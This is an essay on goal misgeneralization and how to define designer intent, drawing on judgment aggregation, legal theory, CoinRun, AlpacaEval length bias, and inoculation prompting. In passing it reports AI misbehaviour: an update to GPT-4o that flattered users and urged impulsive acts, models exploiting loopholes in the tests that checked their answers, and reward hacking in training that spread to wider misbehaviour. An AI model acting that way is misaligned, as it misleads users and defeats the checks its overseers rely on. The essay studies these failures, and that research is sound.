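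The judges often disagreed about what the specification requires, and any two of them gave the same verdict only about 70% of the time. On the requests where OpenAI's five models disagreed most, all five failed 9.7% of the time by the judges' majority verdict, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough to count as a failure. A long written statement of intent can therefore leave readers unsure whether two aims conflict.

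### Three designers vote

Three designers, A, B and C, are building a platform game and have to agree on what the agent should do. They vote on whether the coin matters, whether the end matters, and whether both do. The coin matters if an agent that leaves it behind has failed, and the end matters if an agent that doesn't get there has failed. A thinks both matter, B cares only about the coin, and C cares only about the end.

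| | The coin matters | The end matters | Both matter | It is not the case that both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | no |
| B | yes | no | no | yes |
| C | no | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no | yes |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each designer's are consistent. Most designers accept that the coin matters, and most accept that the end matters, but most deny that both do.

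The pattern of votes comes from List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, who proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem concerns a group of at least two people who judge at least two separate propositions, the conjunction of those propositions, and its negation. Each person's judgments are complete (they accept each proposition or its negation), consistent (they never accept both) and deductively closed (they accept whatever follows from what they accept). The theorem considers procedures for turning these judgments into a group judgment that meet three conditions:

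- Universal domain: the procedure accepts any combination of views that the members could hold under the assumptions above.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which views.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on who accepts it, and in the same way for every proposition.

No procedure that meets all three conditions can guarantee group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

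The votes of A, B and C are enough to prove this for three people. By anonymity and systematicity, the verdict on a proposition depends only on how many people accept it. "The coin matters", "the end matters" and "it is not the case that both matter" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept that both matter, which implies that the coin matters, a proposition it has rejected. For larger groups, List and Pettit use a similar argument, adding members who accept both propositions and members who reject both.

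The theorem shows that groups can contradict themselves, not that they usually do. A team whose members agree won't, and neither will many teams whose members disagree. But a team that wants a guarantee of consistency has to give something up, and List and Pettit describe four practical ways to do so.

The designers could try to bring their views closer together. Suppose C becomes convinced that neither feature matters. The three can then be ordered from A, who accepts the most propositions, through B to C, and the majority agrees with B on every question. The majority always agrees with the middle person when an odd number of people can be ordered so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. But discussion is not guaranteed to produce views that can be ordered this way.

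They could also let one person decide, which gives up anonymity. Or they could vote only on the coin and the end and accept whatever follows, which gives up systematicity. They would then conclude that both matter, although only A thinks so. This method also requires them to agree on which questions come first, and B might reasonably say that the team should first ask whether the agent needs two goals.

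The remaining option is to accept only what has special support, such as a unanimous vote. This gives up completeness. A, B and C are not unanimous about anything on the list, so the team would have no view about either feature.

Some of these methods produce a consistent list but don't determine what the agent should do when it can reach only one of the two features. In such a level, B wants the agent to get the coin and C wants it to reach the end. A wants both, so A can't break the tie. If the team concludes that both features matter, it has the same problem as the single designer who gave two instructions without ranking them.

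### Whether a group has an intent

Courts often interpret a law by asking what the legislature intended, but legal scholars have argued for almost a century about whether a legislature intends anything. Max Radin argued in 1930 that genuine legislative intent is rare at best. *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* (Doerfler, 2017) quotes him calling the chances that several hundred legislators have exactly the same situations in mind "infinitesimally small". Designers who agree on the words "collect the coin" may likewise have imagined different levels, or none beyond those they built.

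The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1992 that Congress is a "they", not an "it". Members may vote for the same bill for different reasons, and some may want it to work while others expect it to fail. Even when each member's preferences are consistent, majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The outcome then depends on the order of the votes, so it may reflect the agenda-setter's choices more than the members' preferences.

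One response is to defend adding up individual intents. *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent* (Tan, 2024) notes that cycles do not arise if legislators' preferences fit on a single scale, such as conservative to liberal. It also points out that elections and courts with several judges face the same mathematical problems, yet few people conclude that elections have no winners.

The main reply to Radin and Shepsle is that a shared intent need not be a sum of individual ones. As Doerfler explains, two strangers walking side by side through a park each intend to walk, but they are not walking together. To walk together, each has to intend that they do so, recognize that the other intends it too, and try to coordinate. People can also share an intention to leave the details to someone else. A company can intend to settle a lawsuit that most of its members have never heard of, because the members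 have given its chief lawyer control over legal strategy.

The legal philosopher Richard Ekins applies a similar idea to legislatures. According to Law & Liberty's *Who's Afraid of Legislative Intent?*, he holds that a vote binds legislators because they all intend the procedure to bind them, and that the legislature's intent is the proposal before it, whatever individual members privately wanted from the bill. Ekins also describes two equal partners who jointly instruct an employee. By default, they act as a firm only when they agree, but they can adopt a rule that changes this.

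Doerfler accepts that groups can share intentions, but he argues that members of Congress share only the intention to pass a text. They have not agreed to treat a bill's sponsors as the authority on its meaning, and they have no way to reconcile the intentions of the committee that drafted it with those of people who later amended it. He therefore recommends treating legislative intent as a useful fiction and reading the law as if a single author had written it.

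Collins and Tan are more optimistic in *Legislative Intent and Agency*. They argue that a legislature can be an agent in its own right, with commitments that it builds up over time through its procedures. On their view, the intent behind a law depends on how the law fits those commitments, and it can differ from what any legislator thinks.

A small design team can be more like Doerfler's company than like Congress. If A, B and C agreed at the start that B would decide what the agent is for, then the team intends it to get the coin, although A wanted more and C wanted something else. This seems to answer Shepsle, but it answers Radin only if the agreement covers the situation at hand. Suppose the three had agreed merely to adopt any sentence that two of them approved, and they approved "collect the coin at the end of the level". They would then have no shared answer about a coin in the middle.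 Collins and Tan could look for one in the team's other commitments, such as an earlier game that rewards coins wherever they lie. Those commitments might well favour the coin, but Collins and Tan could then be attributing to the team an intent that no designer has ever had.

### Whose intent the CoinRun agent frustrated

Cobbe and colleagues wrote CoinRun and left open whether they cared about the coin or the end of the level. A different group, Langosco and colleagues, made the game's agent famous for ignoring the coin. They took their version from the Procgen suite, fixed the coin at the end of the level in training, and then moved it. They describe the suite as a tool for studying how efficiently agents learn and how well they generalize to new levels of the same kind. An agent that runs to the end does well by that standard as long as the coin stays there.

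The mouse in the maze is a clearer case. The original game put the cheese in a random place, which is good evidence that its designers wanted the mouse to find the cheese wherever it was. The corner is therefore a spurious cue under both their intent and that of the later researchers. When the later researchers replaced the cheese with a yellow line, the original designers' wishes about cheese had no obvious bearing on whether colour or shape should matter.

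The verdict on the CoinRun agent therefore depends mainly on what Langosco and colleagues intended, which is reasonable because they trained the agent and decided how to test it. But they were trying to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, so an agent that chased the coin everywhere would have been a disappointing result. Mac Callum's distinction between what someone's words mean and what the person hopes to achieve helps here. The researchers gave the agent the objective of getting the coin, and hoped to learn something from its failure to pursue that objective.

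A teacher who sets a trick arithmetic question may hope that some pupils get it wrong, but their answers are wrong whatever the teacher intends. In CoinRun, by contrast, a supporter of the intent criterion has to say that the agent's behaviour is wrong because of the objective it was assigned. The criterion can allow this, but "what the designers meant the agent to follow" then includes an objective they adopted for a demonstration, even though they may not have wanted the agent to achieve it.

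Someone else could download the same agent to record videos of levels completed quickly, and it would do what that person wanted. This person and the researchers have no procedure for settling who is right about the agent, because they never agreed to decide anything together.

### What each reply costs

A defender of the criterion could make every verdict relative to a named person. The end of the level would then be a spurious cue for Langosco and colleagues and a task feature for the person making videos. This removes the contradiction, and it works well for later users, who don't need to agree. But "the agent misgeneralized" becomes an incomplete claim, like "the shop is to the left", until someone says whose intent is meant. The drawback is more serious for designers who are building one agent together. B and C could both be right about which feature is spurious, each relative to their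 own intent, and still not know which reward code to write. Naming a person also doesn't help when that person has two aims and hasn't ranked them.

An agreed procedure gives a team one verdict, but it can be one that nobody wants. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each claim has a majority of two to one, so if they vote on the claims and accept what follows, they will give up the pay rise. A design team that used the same method could train an agent to follow a feature that every member would have left out. That feature would count as a task feature under the criterion because the designers intended it as a group, even though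 none of them intended it individually.

The defender could instead accept that some features are neither task features nor spurious cues. This is the most candid reply when a designer has no ranking or a team has no procedure, and the criterion already leaves a feature unclassified when its designers never had a preference. But this reply treats a feature that nobody cares about like one that people disagree about, such as the length of a chatbot's answers when some users prefer long answers and others prefer short ones. In the second case, whatever the agent does will frustrate someone, and calling the feature unclassified doesn't help the designers decide whom to disappoint.

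## When the intent forms only after a failure

Even a designer who works alone and has a single aim may not have decided what she wants in a case she has never considered. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the same situation for rule-makers in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, chapter VII of *The Concept of Law* (1961). In his example, a rule bans vehicles from a park. The rule-maker had cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and decided that keeping the park quiet mattered more than letting them in. Then someone brings an electric toy car. The rule-maker did not foresee this case and so has not settled whether quiet matters more than the children's fun. Hart calls this "relative indeterminacy of aim". Deciding about the toy car makes the original aim more definite and also settles what "vehicle" means in this rule.

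The levels with the coin at the end are the cases the designer had in mind, like the cars and buses in Hart's example. Suppose she sees her agent run past a coin in the middle of a level and immediately says this is wrong. On Hart's account, she may be announcing a decision she has only just made. In that case, the end of the level was neither a task feature nor a spurious cue while the agent was training.

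The comparison is weaker than it looks, though. The toy car is a hard case because it brings in a new interest, the children's pleasure, that competes with quiet. Running past a coin serves no such competing interest. Wittgenstein's speaker, who never thought of dice, could still fairly object to them, so failing to foresee a case doesn't by itself leave it undecided. Hart also says aims are more definite in some areas than others. We can ban killing in advance because few circumstances would change our minds about it. His account fits CoinRun better if the coin lies beside a pit that destroys the agent in half its attempts. The designer then has to weigh getting the coin against finishing the level, and she may never have compared the two.

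An objection to Hart also helps the designer who claims that she meant the coin all along. Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Lon Fuller argued against Hart that the language of a rule never determines an outcome by itself. Fuller's counterexample was a working military truck that local people want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule against vehicles was meant to keep out memorials. If it was not, the rule's purpose can decide a case that the rule's author never imagined, and that purpose existed before the truck arrived.

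### Developers who change their criteria

Some of the best evidence about how people form such standards comes from developers who grade the output of language models. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues built a tool called EvalGen (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024). Its users choose criteria for good output and mark sample outputs as good or bad, and the tool selects automatic checks that agree with their marks. Nine practitioners who had built software on language models each tried it for up to 40 minutes. In the standard task, a model had to name up to three well-known entities in each of 100 tweets.

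Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants began by failing any response that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the responses varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call such changes criteria drift.

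The model's instruction not to extract hashtags as entities turned out to be ambiguous. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out entirely, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. A third noticed that the model sometimes kept the symbol and sometimes dropped it, and began to reconsider what the rule should be, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

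The study doesn't establish whether the participants were forming new intents or becoming aware of old ones. Shankar and colleagues write that grading helps people "externalize" their criteria, which suggests that the criteria were already there. But they also write that some criteria depend on the particular outputs people see. Most participants were grading responses to a prompt that the experimenters had written, so they had little chance to form an intent beforehand. A designer who has spent months on a game may have a more definite intent. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle even with more time, but their sessions were too short to show whether they would.

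Later work found the same pattern in other settings. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked experts and ordinary users in nutrition and maths teaching to write criteria after reading only a prompt, and again after reading a response to it. The criteria changed between the two stages. In the second stage, experts, ordinary users and language models all wrote criteria about features explicitly present in the response. The researchers warn that relying on language models at this stage could fit the criteria to a flawed response. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a teaching chatbot, and found that the team regularly discussed revisions to the scoring rubric in its weekly meetings.

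A person's verdict can also change while their standard stays the same. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them they would see it again. Agreement between the two ratings was only moderate (0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect). A researcher's score out of 10 had to change by about 4.4 points before the change could be confidently distinguished from noise. Yet the relative weight they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed stable, so they seem to have applied the same standard inconsistently. The average score rose by 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant, so the title's claim that judgment "drifts" is rather strong.

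People may also revise a verdict because they learned a new fact. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), users rated a language model's responses and then rated them again about 44 hours later. Among the 71 conversations with both ratings, trust was the only quality whose rating changed significantly, and it usually fell when it changed. Some users had tried the advice in the meantime or seen its consequences. Someone who cooks a chatbot's recipe and finds it inedible has learned about that recipe but still wants the same things from recipes. The designer who watches her agent run past the coin may likewise have learned what her agent does without changing what she wants it to do.

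### When longer answers won

In two well-known cases, people rewarded a feature and later declared it unwanted. Neither feature was perfectly correlated with reward, so the intent criterion doesn't strictly apply, but the cases show how people can judge a feature after a failure and whether anyone had recorded an intent beforehand.

The first case is AlpacaEval, an automatic test that compares chatbots. A language model reads two answers to each of 805 instructions, one from the chatbot under test and one from a fixed baseline model, and estimates which is better. The chatbot's score is its win rate against the baseline. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the original designers randomized the order of the two answers because they didn't want order to matter, but did not control for length because people in their data also tended to prefer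 longer answers.

Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could raise their scores by making their models wordier. Dubois and colleagues measured this by telling models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. They then proposed a correction, which models the probability that chatbot $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

$$\text{logistic}\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\text{std}(\Delta)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right).$$

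The $\theta$ terms represent the quality of the two models, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between their answers, and the last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. To estimate what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long, one fits the formula to existing comparisons, sets the length term to zero, and recalculates the win rate.

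| Model and score | Told to be concise | Standard prompt | Told to be detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 preview (the baseline), original | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 preview, corrected | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, original | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, corrected | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

By the original score, the baseline model beat its own standard answers 64.3% of the time just because the prompt asked for more detail. The correction removes most of this advantage. Claude 2.1 still gains five points from the detailed prompt, perhaps because some of the extra detail is useful.

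Dubois and colleagues call length a spurious correlate, although the earlier designers had considered it and decided not to control for it. The aim was still to match human judgement, but the models had changed. Developers now had a reason to make answers longer, and the added length made the automatic judge a worse guide to what people would prefer. Correcting the scores for length raised their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. This part of the case for calling length spurious rests on an empirical discovery, which someone could have made without forming a new intent. But Dubois and colleagues also want evaluations that "prioritize the content rather than the style" of an answer. That is a separate aim, and the original designers' decision not to control for length gives no sign that they shared it.

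Whether length should count also depends on the task, since a longer answer may be better for a legal question than for a request for someone's phone number. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for people who use language models as judges, addresses this general problem. It asks whether the definitions of their criteria depend on the task and, if so, whether anyone has validated them for the task at hand. It also asks what the criteria miss.

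### The sycophantic update

In the second case, OpenAI had written down the relevant intent about ten weeks before the failure. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so rewarding a thumbs-up can also reward agreement.

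Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good and a small group of users liked the new model. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update because of the positive results. Within two days, the update had clearly gone wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night, began restoring the previous version on the Monday, and later called the launch "the wrong call".

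OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), published on 12 February, already had a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that doesn't have the traditional 5-7-5 syllables. An answer that only praises the poem breaks the rule, while the approved answer also points out that it departs from the form. This is much better evidence of an earlier intent than anything in CoinRun, because OpenAI had distinguished praise from useful criticism and said which it wanted.

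The document didn't cover everything that OpenAI later condemned. Its section on sycophancy discusses flattery and changing an answer to agree with the user, but not anger or impulsive acts. Elsewhere, it allows white lies when they are necessary for good conversation. OpenAI also explained that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which hadn't been a primary focus. OpenAI had therefore rejected empty praise before the failure, but it may have decided only afterward exactly how the model should respond to someone who is angry or distressed.

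OpenAI's own accounts also describe rewarded features that diverged from what the company intended. Its first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that desirable qualities such as trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects. A forum thread, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes a passage saying the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user can like an answer today and be worse off for it next month, and a thumbs-up given today can't reflect that later harm.

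Under reward-code intent, the update was at least partly successful, because it gave users more of what they had been rating highly. The company rewarded the wrong thing, so this is not goal misgeneralization in the usual sense. Still, it shows that a designer can have a documented intent, reward something else, and recognize the conflict only after seeing the result.

### A robot that walked on its elbows

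Designers sometimes welcome behaviour they never foresaw. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples from researchers who use simulated evolution, which repeatedly varies candidate designs and keeps those that score best. In one, a team wanted a six-legged robot to have many ways of walking, so that it could switch if a leg broke. They searched for gaits that differed in how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground the whole time. The search found one, in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

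The team could have objected that walking means using your feet, but they took the gait as a pleasant surprise. The same collection describes simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve ways of moving along the ground but instead grew tall and fell over. Falling moved them some distance, which earned a good score, but the researcher treated it as a fault and changed the simulation to prevent it.

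The researchers' existing aims can explain their different reactions fairly well. A lack of foresight can't, because nobody had anticipated either the elbows or the fall. The team with the six-legged robot wanted variety, which the elbow gait provided, while a creature that falls over once can't keep moving. Someone who knew these aims could probably have predicted both verdicts. The elbow gait would have been much harder to judge if the robot had also been meant to carry a camera on its back and nobody had considered whether the camera mattered more than another gait.

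### Was the cue spurious during training?

Suppose a designer's agent runs past a coin on Monday. She watches the recording on Tuesday and decides that the agent should have taken the coin. On Wednesday, before she has retrained it, the agent runs past another one. There are three ways to understand her verdict, and they classify the end of the level differently:

| How to understand Tuesday's verdict | The end of the level during training | Monday's run | Wednesday's run |
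|---|---|---|---|
| She discovered an intent that she already had | Spurious cue | Failure | Failure |
| She formed an intent, and it applies backwards | Spurious cue, but only in retrospect | Failure, but only in retrospect | Failure |
| She formed an intent, and it applies only forwards | Unclassified | Neither success nor failure | Failure |

The first answer is right when there is good evidence that her intent existed before Monday. OpenAI's haiku example is evidence of this kind, and so is her verdict on a similar case, such as an earlier game with coins. Her memory is weaker evidence, because people who have seen a failure can easily believe they had always ruled it out. And if she would have given a different answer on another day, as many of the researchers who rated the same idea twice did, Tuesday's answer may not reflect a settled intent.

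The second answer could be right, because later events can change which descriptions fit an earlier event, even though they can't change what happened. A goal scored in the tenth minute of a football match becomes the winning goal only when the match ends. "Spurious cue" might be a description of this kind. The law sometimes works similarly. Hart observes that people must take reasonable care but may learn what this required only when a court rules that they failed to take it.

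This comparison is limited because drivers can use common judgements of what is reasonable to roughly predict a court's ruling, while an engineer has nothing comparable to go on if the designer hasn't yet formed a preference. If the designer hired a contractor to train the agent, it would be unfair to withhold payment because of Tuesday's decision. The label would also be unstable, since Monday's run would become a success again if she decided on Friday that finishing quickly is what matters.

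The third answer is closest to Hart's toy car example, where the rule-maker had not settled the question before it arose. Under this answer, the agent does the same thing on Monday and Wednesday but fails only on Wednesday, which is odd, but no odder than a new law that bans toy cars from Wednesday onwards. The designer can still regret Monday's run and retrain the agent, but she can't say the run departed from what she had meant.

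Which answer to give depends largely on the version of intent. Stated intent and if-asked intent both depend on what was true before the run, so they support the first answer if the designer had an intent and the third if she had none. The second answer requires later-endorsed intent. It does little harm as a way of talking about Monday, but it is a poor explanation. If the end of the level counts as spurious only because the designer disliked the result, she can't explain what was wrong with the result by saying the agent followed a spurious cue.

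### Is every disliked result a misgeneralization?

Critics can press this circularity further by arguing that if designers can decide after the fact what they meant, they can call any result misgeneralization or success depending on whether they like it. A company could report no misgeneralization by endorsing whatever its models do, and a persuasive model might help it do so.

The way researchers find spurious features gives this charge some support. Bell and Wang write that researchers usually investigate spuriousness only when a test reveals a failure. A feature that causes no trouble may never be labeled spurious, even if the designer would have rejected it if asked. They also describe developers as having only a loose idea of the function they want a model to learn, which leaves plenty of room to fill in the details later.

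But the charge goes too far if it covers every use of the word. The usual definition requires the agent to behave competently and the training reward to be correct, which already excludes many disappointing results. A designer who dislikes how slowly her agent moves hasn't identified a feature that it followed in place of another. And if a designer says that getting the coin matters more than reaching the end of the level, she has to accept an agent that collects the coin and never finishes. If she rejects that agent too, her first statement didn't describe what she wanted.

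The charge is most serious for later-endorsed intent, especially when the designer judges one run without committing to a judgment about any other. It is much weaker against OpenAI's verdict on flattery, because anyone could have compared the update with the published rule before the company admitted its mistake.

### Recording verdicts before training

Designers can largely answer the charge by deciding about separated levels before they train the agent. In CoinRun, this would take a few steps:

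1. List the features that always accompany reward in the training levels, such as the coin, the end of the level and the wall.
2. For each pair, describe or build a level in which the agent can follow only one of the two.
3. Write down which one it should follow, with "no preference" as a permitted answer, and date the record.
4. Train the agent, test it on those levels and compare its choices with the record.
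5. Report any verdict formed after the test separately.

A record made this way ensures that the intent exists before training, even if the designer had none until she saw the question. Answering may create her intent, but any later failure can still be judged by a standard that already existed.

OpenAI was already doing something similar in February 2025. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes a set of difficult prompts for testing how well models follow each principle in the Model Spec, which the company planned to extend with cases from real use. Two months later, OpenAI still had no test for sycophancy among those it used to decide whether to release an update. If a designer writes down her verdicts but skips the fourth step, she can show afterward what she intended, but she won't have prevented the failure.

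The number of pairs also grows quickly. Ten features make 45 pairs, and 50 make 1,225. Designers can record verdicts only on features they have thought of, and they would rarely think of one like brightness in the green part of an image. For a feature that nobody listed, the designer still has to choose among the three answers after the failure.

Hart would probably also have had reservations about holding a designer to an intent she recorded in advance. He warned that people who fix a rule's meaning too rigidly settle future cases "in the dark", and may have to apply the rule where it defeats their own purpose. A designer who writes "always take the coin" before she knows about the pit may later have to choose between following what she wrote and saving her agent.

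Designers can reduce this problem by training a trial agent and watching it in a few separated levels before recording verdicts on new levels for the agent they intend to use. Two of Shankar and colleagues' participants chose to grade outputs before setting criteria and found this very useful, although people who graded first still refined their criteria later. To test how firm the verdicts are, one could follow Zhang, Wang and Chen and show the designer some of the same levels again a few weeks later. If she changes her answer without learning anything new, it would be better to record "no preference" than to hold the agent to either answer.

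Designers should also be free to change a recorded verdict, as long as they keep the old one. *LLJ Cards* asks whether the people who built an automatic judge changed its criteria after tuning it. A designer could answer that question with a dated log of the original verdict, the new one and the reason for the change. If she wrote "take the coin" in March and "avoid the pit, even if that means leaving the coin" in June, readers could see that an agent trained in April and destroyed in the pit had done what she asked at the time.

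## What the criterion implies for intent alignment

Intent alignment is about what an agent was trying to do, while a dated log of verdicts lets readers judge what it did. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is intent aligned if it is trying to do what we want it to do. His stereotypical bad case is an AI that works at cross purposes with people, for example because it wants a great many paperclips while people want to flourish. He had defined alignment in almost the same words in 2018, adding that he meant an assistant's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An agent that heads for the coin but falls into a pit on the way can therefore be perfectly aligned.

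### Two readings of the definition

If the designer wants the coin, "the agent is trying to do what she wants" has two meanings. It can mean that the agent is trying to get the coin, which happens to be what she wants. An agent could do that without any concept of a designer. It can also mean that the agent is trying to do whatever she wants, and goes for the coin only because it believes she wants it. Philosophers call these the *de re* and *de dicto* readings, and Christiano means the *de dicto* one. By his definition, an assistant who brings his employer tea because he wrongly thinks she prefers it to coffee is aligned with her but misinformed.

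Four possible agents show how far the readings differ when the designer wants the coin:

| Agent | Is it trying to get the coin? | Is it trying to do whatever she wants? |
|---|---|---|
| Collects coins, has no concept of a designer | Yes | No |
| Runs to the end, has no concept of a designer | No | No |
| Wants to do as she wishes, believes she wants the coin | Yes | Yes |
| Wants to do as she wishes, believes she wants the end | No | Yes |

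All four agents do equally well in the training levels. In a new level, two of them run past the coin. A recording of that level can't show which one has the motive Christiano cares about, but talking to them might. If the designer says that she wanted the coin, the agent that wants to do as she wishes will turn round, provided it understands her, while the plain runner will carry on. The coin collector gets the coin she wants now, but it will go on collecting coins even if she later decides that finishing levels matters more.

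The intent criterion fits the *de re* reading most easily, because it classifies features such as coins and corners as intended or spurious. On the *de dicto* reading, the agent is supposed to follow the designer's wish, and the coin matters only as long as she wants it. The problem of perfectly correlated features can still arise on this reading, because what she wants may always coincide in training with what she says, what she rewards and what she approves of when she watches. An agent could learn to follow any of these.

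Christiano's definition also doesn't specify whether "what she wants" means what the designer said she wanted, what she would say if asked, what she would later endorse, or what she wrote into the reward code. He has acknowledged that the phrase is even harder to make precise than "trying".

### One bit from a person

If only intent separates the coin from the end of the level, then the agent can't learn from reward in the training levels which one to pursue. Lemma 1 in the first section implies the same thing without any assumption about intent. An agent may still pursue the coin because its inductive bias happens to favour coins, but a designer who doesn't want to rely on luck has to supply other information. One way is to move the coin in 2% of the training levels, so that the existing reward code distinguishes the coin from the end of the level. Researchers have also tested methods that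 need no reward in the new levels.

In *CoinRun*, the 2023 paper named after the game, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues tried to get the missing information from a person in the smallest possible amount. Their agent uses an algorithm for what they call concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept learned in training to situations where its old definition no longer settles the matter. It works as follows:

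1. The agent trains with the coin at the right-hand end and records which situations brought reward and which did not.
2. It explores 50 new levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly right, and saves images from the first 50 time steps. It gets no reward and no information about reward.
3. The algorithm compares these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produces two candidate reward functions. One turned out to score getting to the right, the other getting the coin.
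4. A person looks at two images, each typical of a high score under one candidate, and picks the one that shows the right behaviour. This is a single bit of information.
5. The agent trains for another 100,000 time steps in the new levels and uses the chosen candidate as its reward.

Armstrong and colleagues compared this agent with three others, including a "prudent" one that skipped the person's choice and pursued the average of the two candidates.

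| Agent | New levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, sometimes jumping | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Two candidates, no choice by a person | 65.42% |
| Two candidates, one choice by a person | 71.70% |

The paper describes the last result as a more than fourfold improvement over ordinary training, based on the two agents' margins over the one that always moves right (16.20 points against 3.63). The new agent got the coin in about 21% more levels than the ordinary one, but still missed it in more than a quarter of the levels. The paper gives no score for an agent trained with real reward on randomly placed coins, so it is hard to say how many of the missed levels were too difficult. The algorithm is also proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it arrived at exactly these two candidates.

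The fourth step is the interesting one for the intent criterion, because that is where a person decides whether the coin or the end of the level matters. Ada and Ben could have shared all the earlier steps, and if Ben had then picked the other image, the same procedure would have trained an agent to run to the end. The 50 new levels showed only that the coin can be somewhere other than the end. About half of the gain over ordinary training came before the person's decision, because an agent that pursues both the coin and the end will collect more coins than one that pursues only the end.

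One bit is enough only when there are two candidates and one of them is right. A picture of the agent touching a coin also fits "touch something yellow" and "touch something round", so a person who picks it may endorse a candidate other than the one she has in mind.

### Naming the unwanted feature

Designers of language models can put the missing information into words. Two groups independently tested the same method in 2025 and agreed to call it inoculation prompting. The central experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) is close to a language version of the yellow line. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained the existing model further) on short maths problems whose answers were always in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and kept them when it answered unrelated questions.

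Then they repeated the training with the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" added to every example. When they tested the model without this sentence, it answered in English, often in capitals. When the added sentence was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals. The answers in the training data were the same each time, so the added sentence determined which of two perfectly correlated features the model kept. A designer using this method therefore names the feature she does not want in the added sentence.

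Tan and colleagues explain this by how surprising each habit is. Fine-tuning adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the training answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. One can split this loss into a part for the language and a part for the rest:

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\log p(\text{Spanish} \mid x) - \log p(y \mid \text{Spanish}, x).$$

As a hypothetical example, a model that gives Spanish a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary maths question has a loss of 4.6 from the language alone, so training will strongly push it towards Spanish. If the prompt already says that the model speaks Spanish, the probability might be 0.95 and the loss 0.05. The model then has little left to learn about Spanish, while the loss from the capitals is unchanged. Consistent with this explanation, a prompt has to describe the unwanted behaviour to work. In a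 related experiment with insecure code, a prompt worded much like an effective one, but without its mention of errors in the code, had no useful effect.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) report a test in which the unwanted feature predicts a score. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and all the others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern. When the model was told during training that reviews about ambiance have higher ratings, it avoided most of the loss in accuracy that the pattern otherwise caused. Telling it the same about food or shoe size worked much worse.

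Reinforcement learning gives similar results. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models learned to exploit a loophole in the tests that checked their answers. They did this at rates near 100% while the prompt contained a sentence inviting it, and almost stopped when the sentence was removed. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used the method in Anthropic's training environments and found that it substantially reduced the wider misbehaviour that can follow when a model learns to cheat.

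To use the method, a designer must know the undesired behaviour before training so that she can describe it, as Wichers and colleagues point out. The method helps her with ambiance and capitals, which she can name, but not with a feature she hasn't thought of, such as brightness in the green part of an image. The wording can also matter in ways that are hard to predict. When the aim was to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

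### When the model mislearns the instruction

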